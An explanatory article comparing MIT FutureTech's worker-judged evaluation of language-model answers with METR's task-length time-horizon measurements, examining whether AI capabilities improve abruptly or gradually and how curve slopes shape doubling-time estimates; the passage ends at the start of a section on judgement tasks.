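# Do AI capabilities improve abruptly? Evidence from worker evaluations and task-length measurements

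## Two meanings of an abrupt improvement, and the curve used to look for it

Large language models, which write text and computer code on request, tend to improve from one generation to the next. Researchers measure this by giving different models the same tasks and recording the success rate, the share of answers that meet a set pass mark. Two research groups using this method have reached different conclusions about how the improvement happens. Their disagreement bears on whether AI might go from nearly always failing at a task in a worker's job to nearly always succeeding at it within a short time.

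Suppose a paralegal asks each new AI model to summarize long contracts. If AI improves abruptly at this, she throws away almost every summary for several years, and then within one or two releases she can send almost all of them out unchanged. If it improves gradually, she can use half of the summaries one year and perhaps six in ten the next, so she has time to see the trend.

MIT FutureTech, an interdisciplinary group formed by MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Lab and its Initiative on the Digital Economy (Murray, *How will AI automation hit*), holds that AI capabilities improve gradually. Its main study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), is a worker-based evaluation, in which people with experience of an occupation judged whether AI answers to its tasks would be acceptable on the job. Across over 60,000 judgements on more than 6,000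 text-based tasks, success fell only gently as tasks got longer. Frontier models, the best-performing at their release dates, passed about 60% of 90-minute tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on software and research tasks that took from about a second to 30 hours, and ran AI models on the same tasks. The models' success rate fell steeply as tasks got longer. The task length at which the best models succeed half the time doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Kwa and colleagues present this as an exponential trend. It is described as evidence for "rapid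 surges" in MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), the announcement of the opposing MIT study.

Mertens and colleagues describe a continuum between two patterns, which they call crashing waves and rising tides. In a crashing wave, capability jumps on a narrow set of tasks, while in a rising tide it improves continuously across many tasks at once. Mertens explained the difference to Murray by describing a beach, where a wave suddenly knocks over a few people but a tide raises the water around everyone.

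One reason to expect waves is that a long task may consist of many steps that depend on each other. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and any error is fatal, it completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and almost no thousand-step tasks. If its error rate then falls from 1% to 0.1%, its success rate on hundred-step tasks rises from 37% to 90%, while its success rate on ten-step tasks rises only from 90% to 99%. This effect is weaker for models that notice and repair their mistakes, and Kwa and colleagues found that newer models adapt to their mistakes much better than older ones did.

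The length of a "short time" is less settled. The announcement describes models that go from almost never to almost always succeeding "in just a few years". In the paper, Mertens and colleagues argue that AI is unlikely to go from performing poorly to outperforming workers on a narrow set of tasks "within a single year". The two statements are compatible, and part of the disagreement may be only about the choice of time scale.

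### Quick passage and departure from trend

People debating AI progress often conflate two kinds of abrupt improvement. In the first, AI goes from rarely to routinely succeeding at a task in a short time, while longer tasks stay out of reach. In the second, a new model does much better than expected from the trend in earlier models.

Either kind of abrupt improvement can happen without the other. Suppose the length of tasks that models can complete doubles steadily every seven months, so every release follows the trend. If success rates fall steeply enough as tasks get longer, models will still go from failing at four-hour tasks to completing them within a few releases, while continuing to fail at forty-hour tasks. Now suppose a single release raises the success rate by ten percentage points on everything from five-minute emails to week-long reports. That would be a clear break from the trend,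 but no kind of task would have gone from failure to success.

### The success–duration curve

To see how success depends on length, both groups plot the success rate against task duration, the time that a skilled person needs for the task. Durations run from seconds or minutes to days, so the axis is logarithmic: each step along it multiplies the duration by the same factor. The line that the researchers fit through the results is the success–duration curve. A straight line for the success rate itself would sooner or later run below 0% or above 100%. The formula therefore predicts the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate:

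log-odds of success = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* · log10(duration)

Here *p* is the success rate, *a* sets the height of the curve, and *b* is its slope, the change in log-odds when task duration grows tenfold. Log-odds are about −2.2 at a success rate of 10%, 0 at 50%, about 1.4 at 80% and about 2.2 at 90%. If "nearly always failing" means a 10% success rate and "nearly always succeeding" means 90%, log-odds must rise by about 4.4 for a task to go from one to the other.

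Consider two curves that both pass through 50% at one hour. The steep one, with a slope of −2, falls from 90% for five-minute tasks to 6% for tasks that take 24 hours of work. The flat one, with a slope of −0.27, falls only from 57% to 41% over the same range. Then a slightly better model comes out, with log-odds 0.5 higher at every duration.

| | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 1 day | Duration at which success is 50% |
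|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep curve, old model | 90% | 50% | 6% | 1 hour |
| Steep curve, new model | 93% | 62% | 9% | 1.8 hours |
| Flat curve, old model | 57% | 50% | 41% | 1 hour |
| Flat curve, new model | 69% | 62% | 53% | 71 hours |

On the steep curve, which corresponds to the crashing wave, most of the gain goes to tasks of around an hour, and the day-long task is still almost certain to fail. On the flat curve, which corresponds to the rising tide, every task gains about 12 points.

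One-hour tasks, however, gain the same 12 points on both curves. A steep curve shows that success rates at one moment differ greatly between tasks of different lengths, but measuring how fast the success rate rises for tasks of any one length requires comparing models from different dates.

Both slopes are based on data. Mertens and colleagues obtained −0.27 when they fitted one curve to all their models. For METR's tasks, Kwa and colleagues report that the tasks on which models reach 80% success are four to six times shorter than those on which they reach 50%. Going from 50% to 80% raises the log-odds of success by 1.4, which over a factor of four to six in task length gives a slope between about −2.3 and −1.8 for a typical single model. Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data and got −1.08. This slope is shallower, probably because one curve fitted to models of very different ability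 is flatter than the curve for any one of them, but it is still four times as steep as −0.27.

With a slope of −2, a model that passes 90% of tasks lasting roughly five minutes would pass 10% of tasks about 160 times as long, or roughly thirteen hours. With a slope of −0.27, that factor would have 17 digits. No real set of tasks spans that range, so a model on the flat curve has no region of near-certain success next to a region of near-certain failure.

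### Time horizon and doubling time

A model's time horizon is the task duration at which its fitted success rate equals a stated level, usually 50% or 80%. Log-odds are zero at 50%, so the 50% time horizon is the duration whose base-10 logarithm equals −*a*/*b*. Task duration here means how long the task takes a person. METR (2026) warns against reading the time horizon as how long an AI can work alone, since models usually finish much faster than people.

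The doubling time is how long the time horizon takes to double, measured by model release date. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days for models released from 2019 to early 2025. Using a larger task suite (the fixed set of tasks given to the models), METR (2026) estimated 131 days for the period since 2023.

Most readers learn of METR's findings through these two measures, and both are sensitive to the slope of the curve. In the table, the same gain of 0.5 in log-odds lengthens the time horizon from 1 hour to 1.8 hours on the steep curve, which is less than one doubling, and from 1 hour to 71 hours on the flat curve, which is more than six doublings, even though no task's success rate has changed dramatically. Mertens and colleagues point out that an almost flat curve, shifted slightly upward, would have an extremely short doubling time with virtually no additional automation. They prefer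 to measure speed by the change in success rates over time.

The same thing can happen on part of a curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using a curve that is allowed to bend. They found a nearly flat stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take humans longer are hardly more difficult for AI, so a model can cross that stretch with a modest gain in ability. They estimate that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

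### Which evidence bears on which kind of abruptness

To tell whether models pass quickly from low to high success on a task, we need success rates on comparable tasks for models of different dates. The MIT survey provides these directly, and Mertens and colleagues used it to compare frontier models from 2023–2024 with those from 2025. The newer models' curve was higher by about the same amount of log-odds at every task duration, with almost the same slope. METR's results also bear on the question, but using them requires both the slope and the rate at which the time horizon grows.

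Detecting a departure from trend requires a long series of models in order of release and an estimate of how far each model's value could be off by chance, while the slope is nearly irrelevant. METR's series is the longer of the two, and Kwa and colleagues found one candidate in it. OpenAI's o3 was above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). They took this as a possible sign that progress had sped up in 2024 and early 2025, which would be a faster trend rather than a single leap.

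The estimates for single models are rough, too. METR gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Much of that error is common to all models, because a suite with unusually easy tasks raises every model's estimate. The trend is therefore more certain than any single model's estimate, and comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable than the interval suggests. Still, a model's estimate would have to be far above the trend before we could be confident that the model had departed from it.

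Quick passage is also hard to judge from the curve, for both groups, because the curve averages over many tasks of similar length, whereas the paralegal cares about one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at around 2 hours 17 minutes. It reports that among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest.

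Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across METR's data. When an AI attempted a task several times, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if each attempt had succeeded independently with the probability given by the fitted curve.

So a success rate of 50% largely reflects a mixture of tasks that the model reliably does and tasks that it reliably fails. The average can then rise smoothly while individual tasks switch from failure to success at different times, which their length does little to predict. The MIT data cannot rule this out, because for each example of a task, workers judged answers from five different models, not repeated answers from the same model. A smooth rise in the average is much more reassuring for someone whose job mixes many different tasks, which will not all switch at once, than for someone who does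 one task all day.

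## How workers' judgements measure AI performance, and what they show

The MIT survey starts from O\*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor divides occupations into tasks. One task is "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes". Mertens and colleagues turned thousands of these one-line descriptions into written assignments for 41 language models, and workers scored the models' answers. The study's appendix includes the restaurant bill assignment with two of the answers, and this example is short enough to follow from the database to the score.

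### From a database entry to a score

O\*NET lists 18,786 tasks, many of them physical. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to estimate how much time an average worker would save on each task by using a text-only language model. They kept the 11,768 tasks (63%) with an estimated saving of at least 10%. This threshold is low enough to include tasks that are mostly manual but involve some writing.

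A line such as "prepare checks" is too vague to answer, so the researchers had GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, write six cases for each task, each describing a specific situation in about 150 words and aimed at an experienced worker. In the restaurant bill case, the till system has just failed and a party of five wants three handwritten bills. The tax is 8% on food and 10% on alcohol, starters are half price before six o'clock, the manager has waived the charge for one dish, one guest has a $15 gift card, and two of the bills share a plate of calamari.

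GPT-5 then filtered the cases. Each had to cover a meaningful part of the original task, be answerable in text alone, and contain all the necessary information. The first condition is meant to exclude cases that ask for writing about the work instead of the work itself. In one example from the instructions, a home health aide's task is to help clients wash, dress and eat, and a case that asks for a written procedure for helping clients eat covers at most 10% of that task. GPT-5 rewrote failed cases up to ten times, and the researchers dropped 232 tasks that still had too few valid cases. This left 11,536 tasks with 69,216 cases.

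The restaurant bill task qualifies because a bill is text. A real waiter would also have to find out who ordered what and which discounts apply, but the case includes that information.

The 41 models came out between June 2023 and August 2025. All received the same prompt, which limited answers to 700 words so that the workers would not have too much to read. Since 84% of the answers had fewer than 600 words, Mertens and colleagues think the limit rarely mattered. But it may have shortened those answers too, because the models had the limit in their prompt from the start.

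The researchers recruited workers through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, between September 2025 and July 2026. Participants had to live in the United States and have at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each participant chose a task from a list for that occupation and confirmed that the case for that task was clear, realistic and representative. If it was not, another case replaced it. The participant then scored answers from five models, without knowing that AI had written them, and estimated how long the case would take a person. The study used these estimates, not timed work, as its measure of task duration.

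The scores run from 1 to 9 and describe how a manager would view the answer. Scores of 1 to 3 mean the answer needs too much rework to be useful. Scores of 4, 5 and 6 mean it is useful after major, moderate or minor edits. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 mean it is useful as it stands, and that its quality is minimally sufficient, average or superior. The main pass mark is 7, so an answer succeeds if a manager would accept it unchanged.

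The restaurant bill is an example of a five-minute task. The calamari costs $12, the early discount reduces it to $6, and two bills share it, so each should show $3. The appendix's example of a good answer does this, and its three bills come to $59.84, $8.76 and $9.84. Its example of a bad answer puts $6 on both bills, which charges the guests full price for the calamari, $6.48 too much with tax. The rest of the bad answer is correct. The worker who scored it noted the factual error. Because the bills need correcting before the guests can receive them, the answer should score 6 or below according to the scale's wording.

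Longer cases seldom have a single right answer. In one, a hotel manager has to write a weekend staff schedule that stays within 760 working hours. The bad answer states that the schedule meets the limit but doesn't add up the hours, while the good one lists every shift and reaches a total of 514. Another case calls for a training session on a new login system, including a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. The bad answer has only the words "Access Quick Reference Guide" under the heading for the guide. The good answer has a detailed timetable with instructions for each step, but it also lacks the guide and the quiz, and only advises sending people links to them. A worker may reasonably accept this as a plan for the session, though someone would still have to write the guide and the quiz.

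To screen out low-quality responses, the researchers excluded participants who failed more than one of four attention checks, gave nearly the same score to everything, rushed, contradicted themselves or gave implausible task durations. They discarded about 43% of the data they first collected and gathered replacements. The rule against repetitive scores may have removed some careful workers who found all five answers equally good.

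The screening still allowed one failed attention check, and about 41% of the final evaluations come from people who failed exactly one. If careless scoring had flattened the success–duration curve, we would expect this group's curve to be flatter. It is slightly steeper, with a slope of −0.272 compared with −0.267 for people who passed every check.

### Success by task length and occupation

The July 2026 version of the study covers 60,845 evaluations of answers to about 12,000 cases, drawn from 6,648 tasks. Workers gave 60% of the answers a score of 7 or more. Half of the evaluations concern cases that would take a person 2.75 hours or less. A tenth concern cases that would take half an hour or less, and a tenth concern cases that would take 25 hours or more.

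With duration in minutes, the fitted curve for all models together is:

log-odds of success = 1.017 − 0.269 · log10(duration)

This gives a success rate of about 70% for five-minute tasks, 63% for one-hour tasks and 54% for tasks that take 24 hours of work. A tenfold increase in duration lowers the success rate by 6.6 percentage points from the average of 60%.

Task duration predicts average success rates much better than it predicts whether a single answer passes. When Mertens and colleagues grouped the evaluations into ten bands by duration, the bands' average success rates lay close to a straight line. For single answers, the fitted curve scores about 0.005 on a scale where 0 means that duration does not help to predict whether an answer passes and 1 means that it predicts this perfectly. Some of the slope reflects differences between occupations, because occupations with longer tasks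 tend to have lower success rates. Comparing tasks within the same occupation flattens the slope to −0.17.

The researchers also fitted a separate curve for each of the 22 job families O\*NET uses to group occupations. The table shows nine of them. The standard error indicates how far the estimated slope is likely to be off by chance.

| Job family | Evaluations | Success rate | Average task duration | Slope (standard error) |
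|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 1,770 | 66% | 2.9 hours | −0.39 (0.11) |
| Architecture and engineering | 2,725 | 55% | 21.3 hours | −0.34 (0.08) |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 56% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 (0.06) |
| Management | 6,510 | 56% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 (0.06) |
| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 64% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 (0.07) |
| Food preparation and serving | 1,275 | 65% | 2.4 hours | −0.01 (0.12) |
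| Installation, maintenance and repair | 920 | 69% | 5.1 hours | 0.06 (0.19) |
| Legal | 600 | 50% | 10.1 hours | 0.07 (0.20) |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 175 | 68% | 4.5 hours | 0.21 (0.43) |

Success rates range from 50% in legal work, the job family that includes paralegals, to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. The 69% covers only the parts of the work that a mechanic could deliver as text, so it does not mean that language models can do 69% of a mechanic's job.

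In eleven of the 22 job families, the success rate falls with task duration by more than chance would easily explain. In the other eleven, including food service, the slope is not distinguishable from zero. For the smallest families this is weak evidence of a flat curve, since 175 evaluations of farming tasks are compatible with a wide range of slopes, though not with a very steep one. Subtracting two standard errors from every family's estimate leaves none below about −0.65, while the same researchers obtained −1.08 from METR's data. Computer and mathematical occupations, the family closest to METR's software tasks, have a slope of −0.29, almost the same as the survey as a whole.

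### Newer models and larger models

The figures above mix models of different ages and sizes. To see how models improve, Mertens and colleagues compared the 2025 models with those from 2023 and 2024. They also compared models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) with smaller ones. Some commercial models' parameter counts are not public, so the grouping by size relies partly on estimates.

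The fitted curves give these success rates:

| | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from 2023–2024 | 65% | 58% | 48% |
| Models from 2025 | 72% | 66% | 58% |
| Smaller models | 65% | 59% | 51% |
| Larger models | 74% | 67% | 57% |

The newer models' curve lies above the older models' curve and runs almost parallel to it. Larger models also do better than smaller ones at every task length, but their advantage shrinks from nearly ten percentage points on five-minute tasks to six on 24-hour tasks, so their curve is steeper. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require additional training in how to combine many short steps, which size alone does not provide.

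The newer group also contains a higher proportion of large models, which could account for part of its lead. When the researchers controlled for both size and release date, the newer models' advantage on a one-hour task shrank by about a fifth, from 0.37 to 0.30 in log-odds. Size therefore doesn't explain most of the gain, and the gain remains about equal across task durations.

AI performance could improve by similar amounts at every task duration and still advance in a wave in one kind of work, for example with rapid progress in law and none in management. The researchers checked this by comparing older and newer models within each job family, using only tasks that both groups had answered. Performance improved by similar amounts in most families, with a few exceptions. This is fairly strong evidence against waves across a whole job family, but much weaker evidence about single occupations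 or particular kinds of task, because a job family can contain dozens of occupations, and gains in some can offset stagnation in others.

### Progress between 2024 and 2025

For the pace of improvement, the study looks only at frontier models. The list for the second quarter of 2024 consists of GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B. The list for the third quarter of 2025 has ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers added the release date to the formula, in years since January 2023, and fitted it to the 31,596 evaluations of frontier models:

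log-odds of success = 0.438 + 0.411 · (release date) − 0.308 · log10(duration)

The middle number is the yearly gain, which is how much the log-odds of success on a task of fixed duration rise for models released one year later. A gain of 0.411 multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5 each year, which would raise a success rate from 50% to 60% in one year.

This formula gives the rise from about 60% to 71% on 90-minute tasks between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Over the same fifteen months, it gives a rise from about 69% to 79% on five-minute tasks and from about 51% to 63% on 24-hour tasks. At the end of the period, frontier models reached 80% only on tasks of up to about five minutes. Mertens and colleagues also express the trend as a doubling time of 2.7 months, which depends heavily on how flat the curve is.

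These numbers show a smooth rise partly because the formula can only produce a smooth rise. It applies the same yearly gain to every task duration and every date. If all the progress had come in one quarter, the formula would have spread it evenly over the whole period.

To test this assumption, the researchers fitted a separate curve to each quarter, with its own height and slope. These estimates were less precise but showed the same pattern as the smooth trend. The researchers also let the slope change steadily with release date and found no clear change (0.027 per year, with a standard error of 0.031).

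The quarterly check is weakened because a model can stay on the frontier list for several quarters. Seven of the ten frontier models in the third quarter of 2025 were also on the list in the previous quarter, so a large improvement in one new model would change the average only modestly.

In the first version of the study, from March 2026, Mertens and colleagues ran a stricter test by repeating the analysis with shorter lists that shared no model between quarters. Their measure of progress, the time the failure rate takes to halve, was 2.5 to 3.4 years with these lists, depending on task duration, compared with 2.4 to 3.2 years with the usual lists. The pace of the overall trend therefore does not depend on the overlap between quarters, although the error margins were much wider with the shorter lists.

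The data show that frontier models did not go from rare to routine success on tasks of any particular length over these six quarters, though their success rates may have jumped by a few percentage points from one quarter to the next.

### The projection for 2030

If the yearly gain stays the same, Mertens and colleagues expect frontier models to succeed on most text-based tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030. The success rate on a task of median duration was 57% in the second quarter of 2024 and would reach 90% around the end of 2028. The last few points take longest, because a fixed gain in log-odds adds fewer percentage points as the success rate approaches 100%.

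The researchers call these estimates an upper bound, which is best read as a judgement that progress is more likely to slow down than to speed up. Developers have already increased the computing power behind frontier models by several orders of magnitude, and further increases may become too expensive. Improvements in algorithms may be slowing down, and chips may be approaching physical limits. However, the data do not rule out progress faster than the trend.

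The projection also extends beyond the range of the data. Frontier models in the survey reached fitted success rates of roughly 50–80% on tasks of most lengths, so the projected path from there to 97% depends on the mathematical form of the curve. Mertens and colleagues tried a second form, which gives the two ends of the curve different shapes, and got similar results. The error bands around their projection reflect only uncertainty in the yearly gain, not the possibility that the trend itself will change.

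The projection is also not independent evidence that improvement is gradual. Mertens and colleagues write that the projected gains are "gradual rather than abrupt", but a formula with a constant yearly gain and a fairly flat curve always produces gradual gains.

### What changed between March and July

The two versions use the same survey, but the second has more than three times as many evaluations.

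| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Tasks | over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Success rate, all models | 60% | 60% |
| Slope, all models | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Job families with a statistically significant slope | 6 of 22 | 11 of 22 |
| Headline for frontier models, 2024-Q2 to 2025-Q3 | about 50% to 65% on tasks of 3–4 hours | about 60% to above 70% on tasks of 1.5 hours |
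| Projection for most tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

The estimated trend barely changed between the March and July versions, although the July headline reports higher success rates. The two headlines refer to tasks of different lengths. For 90-minute tasks, the March formula gives a rise in the success rate from about 60% to 70%, almost exactly as in July. For tasks of three to four hours, it gives a rise from about 56% to 67%, which is smaller than the rise from 50% to 65% in the March headline. That headline may instead rest on the noisier estimate for the second quarter of 2024 alone.

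Most of the increase in the projection also comes from moving the target date from 2029 to 2030, since one more year at the pace estimated in March would raise 80–95% to about 85–97%.

Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* reports that AI models could complete roughly 50% of text-based tasks in 2024 and 65% in 2025, but it omits the task length. In the study, these are the success rates of frontier models on tasks of three to four hours. The same models did better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

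The number of job families with a significant slope rose from six to eleven because more data made the estimates precise enough to distinguish even shallow slopes from chance, not because the curves became steeper. The clearest example is personal care and service, where the slope became shallower. In March it was −0.93, based on 485 evaluations. Mertens and colleagues singled it out as a notable exception to the flat pattern, and it was the first version's strongest sign of a possible crashing wave. With 1,770 evaluations the slope is −0.39, still the steepest of all the job families but much closer to the rest.

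### Limits of the survey

The success rates cover only selected work tasks. GPT-4 first picked tasks where it estimated that a language model would save time, and GPT-5 then kept only cases that a model could complete in text. Both steps probably make the success rates higher than they would be for work in general. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and the cases it wrote could conceivably have suited it slightly better than they suited other models.

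The selection of workers may also have biased the results. In the March version of their paper, Mertens and colleagues noted that their sample contained too much white-collar work, and that occupations whose workers are hard to recruit may also be hard to automate. The July version still covers only 58% of the tasks in the survey pool, so some of this bias may remain. The March version also lists Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organization, and an unnamed technology company as funders. This is no reason to dismiss the results, but readers cannot judge whether the company has an interest in them.

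The survey covers 41 models, none released after August 2025. Data collection continued until July 2026, but workers were still scoring answers from the same models, so the survey cannot show whether progress stayed gradual in newer ones.

The most important limit may be that the tasks were restricted to self-contained text. The models could not open a file, use other software, check a result by running it or ask a colleague what was missing. Each produced one answer to a description that already contained the relevant facts. In a workplace, collecting those facts can be a large part of the job. The hotel manager, for example, would need to find out who had called in sick and when the linen was due before drawing up a schedule. Mertens and colleagues point out that supplying such facts to a model may be difficult, costly or against regulations.

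## How task-length measurement works, and what it shows

In METR's tests, unlike in the MIT survey, a model works on a computer. It can open files, run programs and see whether they worked, and it continues until it submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. Software then checks the result. This lets METR test work that takes a person many hours, as long as software can check whether the model succeeded.

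### Choosing the tasks

Kwa and colleagues assembled their first suite of 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 problems in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, which take a person one minute to 30 hours. Seven tasks are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, with a time limit of eight hours. The other 66 are single steps from a programmer's day that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Kwa and colleagues wrote these to measure early models, since even GPT-3 scored zero on the other two sets.

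An HCAST task has written instructions and often comes with code, data or documentation. A professional should be able to do the task without knowing the company or project behind it. METR had people complete every task at least once to make sure it was possible. It keeps most of the tasks private so that developers do not train models on them.

Few tasks in the suite fall between about 15 seconds and four minutes, which makes time horizons in that range harder to measure.

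### Timing people

Kwa and colleagues paid professionals with about five years of relevant experience to do the longer tasks. The professionals worked in the same computer environment as the AI models, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR employees did the one-step tasks themselves, using a web application that timed short answers precisely. In total, the timings come from over 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work.

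The duration of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the duration is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. The geometric mean gives less weight to a single very slow attempt, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts AI success better.

Failed attempts do not count towards a task's recorded duration, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. If one person finishes a task in four hours and two others give up after six, its recorded duration is four hours. Kwa and colleagues excluded failures partly because many seemed to have causes that do not apply to AI, such as boredom or a pay scheme that made it worthwhile to give up early and try another task. But they suspect that the longest tasks, which people often failed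 more than half the time, take longer than recorded. If so, the models' time horizons are also longer than reported.

Some task durations come from other methods. The researchers estimated the durations of 21 HCAST tasks. On RE-Bench, everyone had eight hours to get the best score they could, so the duration is always eight hours, and the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

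Even an accurate timing may be a poor measure of how hard the work is. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Kwa and colleagues also fitted a success–duration curve to the people, as they would for a model. The people's 50% time horizon was about 90 minutes, shorter than the 110 minutes of OpenAI's o3. They think the pay scheme made the human figure artificially low, and warn against comparing the two directly.

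### Running and scoring the AI agents

A language model only produces text, so METR combines it with a program called a scaffold that lets it act. The combination is an AI agent. In the simplest scaffold, the model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next. OpenAI's o1 seemed to struggle with this, so Kwa and colleagues gave it a more elaborate scaffold, in which the model proposes six commands and rates them, and the scaffold runs the highest-rated one. A time horizon therefore describes a model together with its scaffold, and a better scaffold might lengthen it.

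Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Software scored each attempt from 0 to 1, and many tasks allow only a 0 or a 1. For the rest, the researchers set a pass mark to match human performance. On HCAST, this pass mark is the target score that the timed professionals had to reach.

Some tasks are variants of each other, such as making a 3-by-3 crossword and a 5-by-5 crossword. To keep large families of variants from dominating the result, Kwa and colleagues weight each task by 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family. Nine variants of a task together count as much as three unrelated tasks.

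### From attempts to a time horizon

The researchers fit a separate curve for each model:

log-odds of success = *β* · (log10(*h*) − log10(*t*))

Here *t* is the task duration, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* measures how steeply success falls. This is the straight line from earlier, with slope *b* = −*β* and height *a* = *β* · log10(*h*). Nguyen and Fithian point out that the method is a form of item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions. The method uses human time in place of a question's difficulty.

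Claude Opus 4.5 can serve as an example. On the original suite, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, its time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers determine the whole curve. Between 50% and 80%, log-odds rise by 1.39. The longer horizon is 10.7 times the shorter one, a difference of 1.03 in base-10 logarithms. Dividing 1.39 by 1.03 gives a slope of −1.35, and with duration in minutes the curve is:

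log-odds of success = 3.31 − 1.35 · log10(duration)

The table applies this curve to the durations of five tasks that Kwa and colleagues describe. The percentages are averages for tasks of each length, not the model's results on these tasks.

| Task | Time for a person | Fitted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds | 99% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 96% |
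| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 88% |
| Write a script that converts data files, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes | 72% |
| Make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster | 8 hours | 43% |

The success rate is 90% on tasks of about seven minutes and would fall to 10% only on tasks of about 200 hours, several times longer than any task in the suite. This curve is flatter than the curves for the models in the original paper, whose 50% horizons were only four to six times as long as their 80% horizons.

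The difference may come partly from the fitted curve, which has only two adjustable numbers and so cannot fit the results for short and long tasks separately. If a model improves only on the hardest tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can get shorter without the model getting worse at anything. Opus 4.5 may therefore have been more reliable than older models on half-hour tasks even though, as The Decoder notes, its 80% horizon was about the same as theirs.

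Across the models in the original paper, the 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. To see what had changed, Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts. An early version of GPT-4 repeated an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. The most common failure for o1 was abandoning the task or submitting an answer too early (16 of 32). The comparison is not entirely fair to o1, because the tasks it failed were harder.

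### A larger suite, then longer and more open-ended tasks

A task suite can measure a model only if it contains tasks that the model fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones as models improved. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 of at least eight hours, up from 14. Some models' time horizons changed under the new version, which METR attributes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and only in small part to new testing software.

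The larger suite was soon too easy as well. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's task-length estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the results gave little evidence of where its limit was.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, concerns abilities that would help AI speed up AI research. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

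The exponential trend continued. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal does not give the success rate, but METR's headline figures normally refer to 50%. If Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours and the old ratio of four to six still applies, its 80% horizon is between 7 and 10 hours. With Opus 4.5's ratio, it would be under 4 hours.

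These numbers depend on task durations that are hard to check. Newsroom America describes the added tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer, and timing enough professionals on week-long projects would be very expensive. If tasks estimated at 40 hours really took 20, the time horizon would be half as long, a difference of 3.6 months of progress at the reported pace. An error that affects only the longest tasks would also distort the trend. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, had raised this concern about the older suite, where most of the long tasks also lacked human timings.

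### Tasks that require judgement

Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. This works best when a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to decisions whose results may not be clear for months, such as which research direction to pursue. METR therefore also tested models on work that requires judgement.

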